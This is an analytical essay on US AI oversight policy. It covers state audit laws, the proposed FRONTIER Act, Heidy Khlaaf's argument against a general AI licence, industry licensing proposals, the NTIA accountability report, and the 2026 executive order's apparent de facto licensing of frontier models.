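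According to PYMNTS, the technology industry group TechNet warned that without clear national standards, private auditors would have to make highly subjective judgements about safety. An auditor who only compares a company's conduct with its published framework has less room for such judgements, but also learns less about whether the model is safe. OpenAI and Anthropic both supported the bill. Miller (2026), in *Illinois AI oversight law enacted, but questions loom over implementation*, reported that industry lobbyists planned to seek amendments, so other details may change before 2028.

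California began by organising the auditors. SB 813, signed in September 2026, creates a framework for independent verification organisations, with rules on their expertise, methods and independence. Developers do not have to use these organisations, according to the Office of Sen. Jerry McNerney's *Newsom Signs McNerney's Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*. A companion law, AB 1405, sets up a state register and bars unregistered auditors from offering AI audits. Virginia has asked a legislative commission to study licensing auditors, the Transparency Coalition reports. These measures may improve quality, but Goodman had warned that overly strict credentials could also reduce the supply of auditors.

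The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bipartisan bill in the U.S. House of Representatives, would go further than Illinois. It would require large developers to have an independent auditor check each year whether they comply with their own frameworks. A verifier licensed by the Commerce Department would also judge whether the very largest developers had reduced catastrophic risk to an acceptable level. The verifier would have to prove its independence from the AI industry, and could lose its licence if models it had approved turned out to fall short.

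Unlike the Illinois law, the bill also defines "acceptable". A developer must reduce catastrophic risk until the model's expected benefits outweigh it, taking account of the size and probability of both. The law therefore sets the threshold, as Khlaaf wanted, but the threshold is more lenient than ALARP. A model with expected benefits worth $10 billion and expected catastrophic harm of $4 billion would pass the bill's test without further risk reduction. Under ALARP, the developer would also have to spend $1 billion if that would halve the harm.

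The Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, the bill's lead sponsor, says it would create a uniform national standard for audits to prevent a patchwork of state rules, so it could displace the Illinois requirement. As of September, LegiScan's tracking page, *FRONTIER Act* (2026), listed no action since the bill was introduced and referred to committee on 23 July.

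## Treating AI as software and rejecting a general licence

The FRONTIER Act would license some of the people who check AI models. When NTIA asked for comments in 2023, some of the largest AI companies wanted the government to license the models themselves. Khlaaf opposed any general licence for AI. She argued that AI systems are an extension of other software because people develop them by "identical mechanisms". She also argued that they contain no unique software component that would justify one.

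Khlaaf predicted "significant overreach" from a general licence for AI. A licensing law has to define AI, and the Request's broad definition, read literally, includes spam filters, satnavs and the programs banks use to flag suspicious payments. A licensing agency would have to process applications for a large share of the world's software or keep deciding what to leave out.

Her alternative was existing software practice for developers and sector-by-sector rules from government.

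### Existing practice first

Khlaaf named several standards that developers could start from, but explained little about them.

| Standard | Where it applies | What it asks of a developer |
|---|---|---|
| IEC 61508 | Electronic safety systems in many industries | Identify the hazards, decide how reliable each safety function must be, and develop it to match |
| DO-178C | Software in aircraft | Grade software from A (failure could be catastrophic) to E (no effect on safety), with stricter checks for the higher grades |
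| UL 4600 | Autonomous products, chiefly self-driving vehicles | Write a safety case for the whole product, including any machine learning |
| NIST 800-154 | Computer systems that hold sensitive data | Work out how an attacker could reach the data and which defences would block each route |

IEC 61508 has four levels of reliability. At the lowest, a safety function that runs continuously is allowed to fail dangerously about once in 100,000 hours, and at the highest about once in 100 million. Nobody can test software for long enough to confirm the second figure, so the standard prescribes stricter development methods at the higher levels.

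Khlaaf told NTIA that existing AI systems did not follow even "rudimentary" practices, such as those in IEC 61508 and NIST 800-154. Until developers followed them, she argued, it would be hard to tell which technical barriers hindered accountability. Some failures of AI products do come from ordinary software bugs. In March 2023, a bug in an open-source library let some ChatGPT users see the titles of other people's conversations, and engineers could fix it without knowing how language models work.

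Khlaaf's advice was sensible, but she cited no survey, incident or named company to support the accusation. Her examples are also odd. IEC 61508 is a demanding standard, and she thought such procedures were too rigorous for most AI applications. NIST had published 800-154 only as a draft, in 2016. In the firm's summary, Khlaaf also listed ODDs among the basic practices that AI developers had neglected, although she had proposed her own version for AI only three months earlier.

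### Rules for each field of use

Under Khlaaf's approach, different rules could apply to the same model depending on its use. A company that used it to summarise hotel reviews would need no special permission. If another company built it into a device that reads X-rays, the FDA's rules for medical devices would apply. Khlaaf objected to a licence for AI as a class, but for safety-critical uses she wanted a regulator to grant a certificate or licence only if it was satisfied with the developer's safety case.

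Regulators already have some suitable powers, as Goodman described in the Report. The FDA sorts medical devices into three classes by risk. Makers can sell most devices in the lowest class without prior review, most in the middle class require a 510(k) notification, and most in the highest require approval. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) can set "special conditions" for an aircraft whose unusual features its rules don't adequately cover. It has done this for the cybersecurity of some aircraft, and Goodman thought it might be able to do the same where AI affects cybersecurity.

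Khlaaf wanted further rules where AI causes new kinds of harm, such as bias in facial recognition. Police forces, shops, landlords and airports use this technology, so no single regulator covers it. NIST has tested facial recognition products since 2002 and found that their accuracy can differ by race or gender, but it has no power to keep a biased product off the market. Khlaaf did not say who should write the new rules, or who should look out for harms that no sector regulator is responsible for.

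Other commenters addressed this gap. Google DeepMind proposed a "hub-and-spoke" model, in which sector regulators would oversee AI with guidance from a central agency such as NIST. The Future Society, a non-profit that works on AI governance, feared that without cross-sector rules, developers of general-purpose systems would face a "regulatory vacuum" and compete by cutting corners on safety.

### How far the comparison with software holds

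"Identical" is too strong a word for how people develop AI and other software. A programmer writes the rules that a payroll program follows, and a reviewer can find the line that calculates the tax. The developers of a language model write the code that trains it, but training sets its billions of numerical weights. DO-178C expects developers of the most critical aircraft software to trace each requirement to the code that implements it. Developers can't do this for what a language model has learned, because nobody can point to the weights that implement a requirement such as "never explain how to make a nerve agent".

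Khlaaf weakened the premise by conceding that the capabilities and failure modes of large language models were "not yet fully understood". She did not ask whether this gap in knowledge made these models different from other software.

The comparison does hold for much of an AI product. A chatbot depends on databases, logins and servers that engineers can secure with conventional methods. UL 4600 also shows that a safety standard can cover machine learning if it requires a convincing argument that the whole product is safe. And ignorance about models is an awkward reason to license them, because an agency that doesn't know how a model might fail doesn't know what to test.

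But not knowing how a model will be used is a bigger problem for regulation by sector. The FDA examines a product when a company wants to sell it for a medical purpose. If a new general-purpose model turns out to be very good at breaking into computers, hospitals, banks and power companies are all in danger as soon as criminals can use it, even if none of them has bought an AI product. Somebody would have to examine the model before its release, when most of its uses are still unknown.

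### Licences for the most capable models

OpenAI's *Comment on NTIA AI Accountability Policy* (2023) supports licensing because the company thought future generations of the most capable models might seriously endanger public safety. It suggested that a developer might need a licence to create a model likely to be more capable than those already shown to be safe. Licence holders might have to assess risks before deployment and adopt state-of-the-art security. It also suggested licence requirements for firms that supply computing power, and registration of the largest training runs.

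OpenAI pointed out that licences are common in air travel, power generation, drug manufacturing and banking. Khlaaf took her methods from some of the same industries. But a drug regulator approves a medicine for a stated purpose, while OpenAI proposed a licence to create a model that people could use for almost anything. Khlaaf held that there could be no regulation without a defined context, so she would have had trouble accepting such a licence.

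However, her argument about overreach does not refute OpenAI's proposal. The company noted that its methods required a "unique scale of computing resources", which could identify the developers who needed extra rules. Illinois later used a threshold of this kind, set far above the computing power a spam filter needs. But developers may learn to train equally dangerous models with less computing power, which a fixed threshold would miss.

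Goodman collected similar proposals from other organisations. Microsoft wanted developers to give notice of large training runs, look for dangerous capabilities and let internal and outside experts test a model extensively before release. A new agency would run the scheme. The Center for AI Safety, a non-profit research group, proposed requiring a certificate for powerful systems that covered information security, safety culture and technical safety. SaferAI, another non-profit, thought most risk assessment should happen before training starts, since a system could be dangerous during training.

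Engine, which represents start-ups, warned that compulsory certification would create a "regulatory moat" around large companies. Generally Intelligent, a smaller AI company, also expected licensing to disadvantage newcomers. The International Center for Law & Economics said a developer might have to wait for permission even to correct errors in a product already in use.

These critics had good reason to be suspicious of OpenAI and Microsoft, which could afford a licence more easily than their competitors, but the Center for AI Safety had no models to sell. The risk that a licence would protect large firms from competition also depends on who needs one. A start-up with ten employees could not easily pay for a long application, but a company that can spend hundreds of millions of dollars on training probably could. Established firms might still benefit if the agency modelled its rules on their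 practices. The delay to corrections is easier to solve, since a law could let developers make urgent fixes before reporting them.

### What the Report did about licensing

Goodman called a requirement to certify every AI system "impractical", citing only Trail of Bits in support (note 223). She reasoned that AI would become part of so many products and processes, whereas Khlaaf argued that the definition of AI does not separate it from other software. Goodman could therefore agree with Khlaaf's conclusion without accepting that AI is ordinary software, and elsewhere she wrote that AI accountability "poses new challenges and requires new approaches".

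Goodman also recommended further consideration of a narrower licence, for some high-risk models and systems and for AI in high-risk fields such as health care and finance. The Report describes licensing as a form of mandatory certification before release, and says the government would have to balance its benefits against easy entry into the market. Goodman thought a little extra friction could give accountability measures "breathing room" to catch up.

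Goodman found "strong arguments" for regulation by sector, but noted that some sector regulators lacked the expertise to oversee AI and that general-purpose models created risks in every field. She wanted the government to be able to set baseline requirements across sectors and support the sector regulators. An existing or new agency could do this, and could also review and certify high-risk models before release. On this point, the Report is closer to the positions of OpenAI and Microsoft than to Khlaaf's.

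Section 5.4 of the Report, on cybersecurity, comes closer to Khlaaf's advice to begin with existing practice. Goodman wrote that AI policy could "employ, adapt, and expand upon" existing cybersecurity and privacy arrangements. She especially liked the idea of a bounty programme for finding weaknesses in AI systems, which Khlaaf and her co-authors had proposed in 2020. But Goodman credited the suggestion to Google DeepMind's comment and did not cite Trail of Bits in the section, so the resemblance is weak evidence that Trail of Bits influenced it.

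The same section gives a good example of regulation without a licence. Over two decades the Federal Trade Commission brought dozens of cases against businesses over data security or privacy, some for breaking their own public promises, and in many of them it required outside audits. It acted under a general law on unfair and deceptive trade practices, which also covers companies that sell AI.

### Federal policy since 2025

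Goodman intended her recommendations to build on Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed in October 2023. The order required developers of certain highly capable models to disclose information to the government. President Trump rescinded it on 20 January 2025, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

In April 2026 Anthropic announced that its new model Mythos had powerful hacking abilities, and on 2 June Trump signed Executive Order 14409. Published in the Federal Register, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) directs agencies to design a voluntary framework for testing the most capable models. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models it covers, using classified benchmarks of their cyber abilities. Developers can give the government access to a model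 for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners. Under section 3(c), the framework cannot be read as authorising a mandatory licence. Just Security, a law and policy journal, pointed out that the president could not lawfully have created one without an existing statutory power or a new law.

Ten days later the Commerce Department used an existing power to apply export controls to Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models, which forced the company to withdraw them from public access until 1 July. On 26 June OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners at the government's request, and in July the administration cleared a broad launch. In the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, Adam Conner argued that the framework was voluntary "in name only". He returned to the subject in October with *The Many Open Questions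 About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI...* (2026) in Lawfare. The center leans left, but *What Should Be Done* (2026), a post from the right-leaning think tank Foundation for American Innovation, had already described the order in much the same way.

The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* offers a different reading, in which section 3(c) is a firm rejection of an "FDA for AI" but the government's benchmark is something a future mandatory system would need.

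Conner's description fits the events of June and July, when one company lost the right to offer its models to the public and another waited for the government's approval before a full launch. An ordinary licence has published conditions, but the White House did not release the framework it finalised in August, as reported in CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. In mid-October the public still did not know which models the framework covered.

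The secrecy of the rules raises Engine's earlier worry in a new form. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) reported that the companies that had read the rules were the big ones, and that open-source developers had largely missed the preview. But the administration planned to exempt lower-cost "open" models, according to *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost 'open' models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026). That would spare some small developers a review, but give the government less warning if one of those models proved dangerous. The Congressional Research Service saw further possible gaps if major developers declined to take part or if the review was too short to find the risks.

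The scheme avoids the overreach that Khlaaf predicted because it covers a few models and one main danger, cyberattacks. But in the industries she admired, the regulator sets safety goals that a developer can learn before applying, and the developer argues its case against them. Conner wants Congress to write rules for the most capable models. Those rules would let a president restrict a model temporarily, but the president would have to disclose the decision and let the developer challenge it in court.
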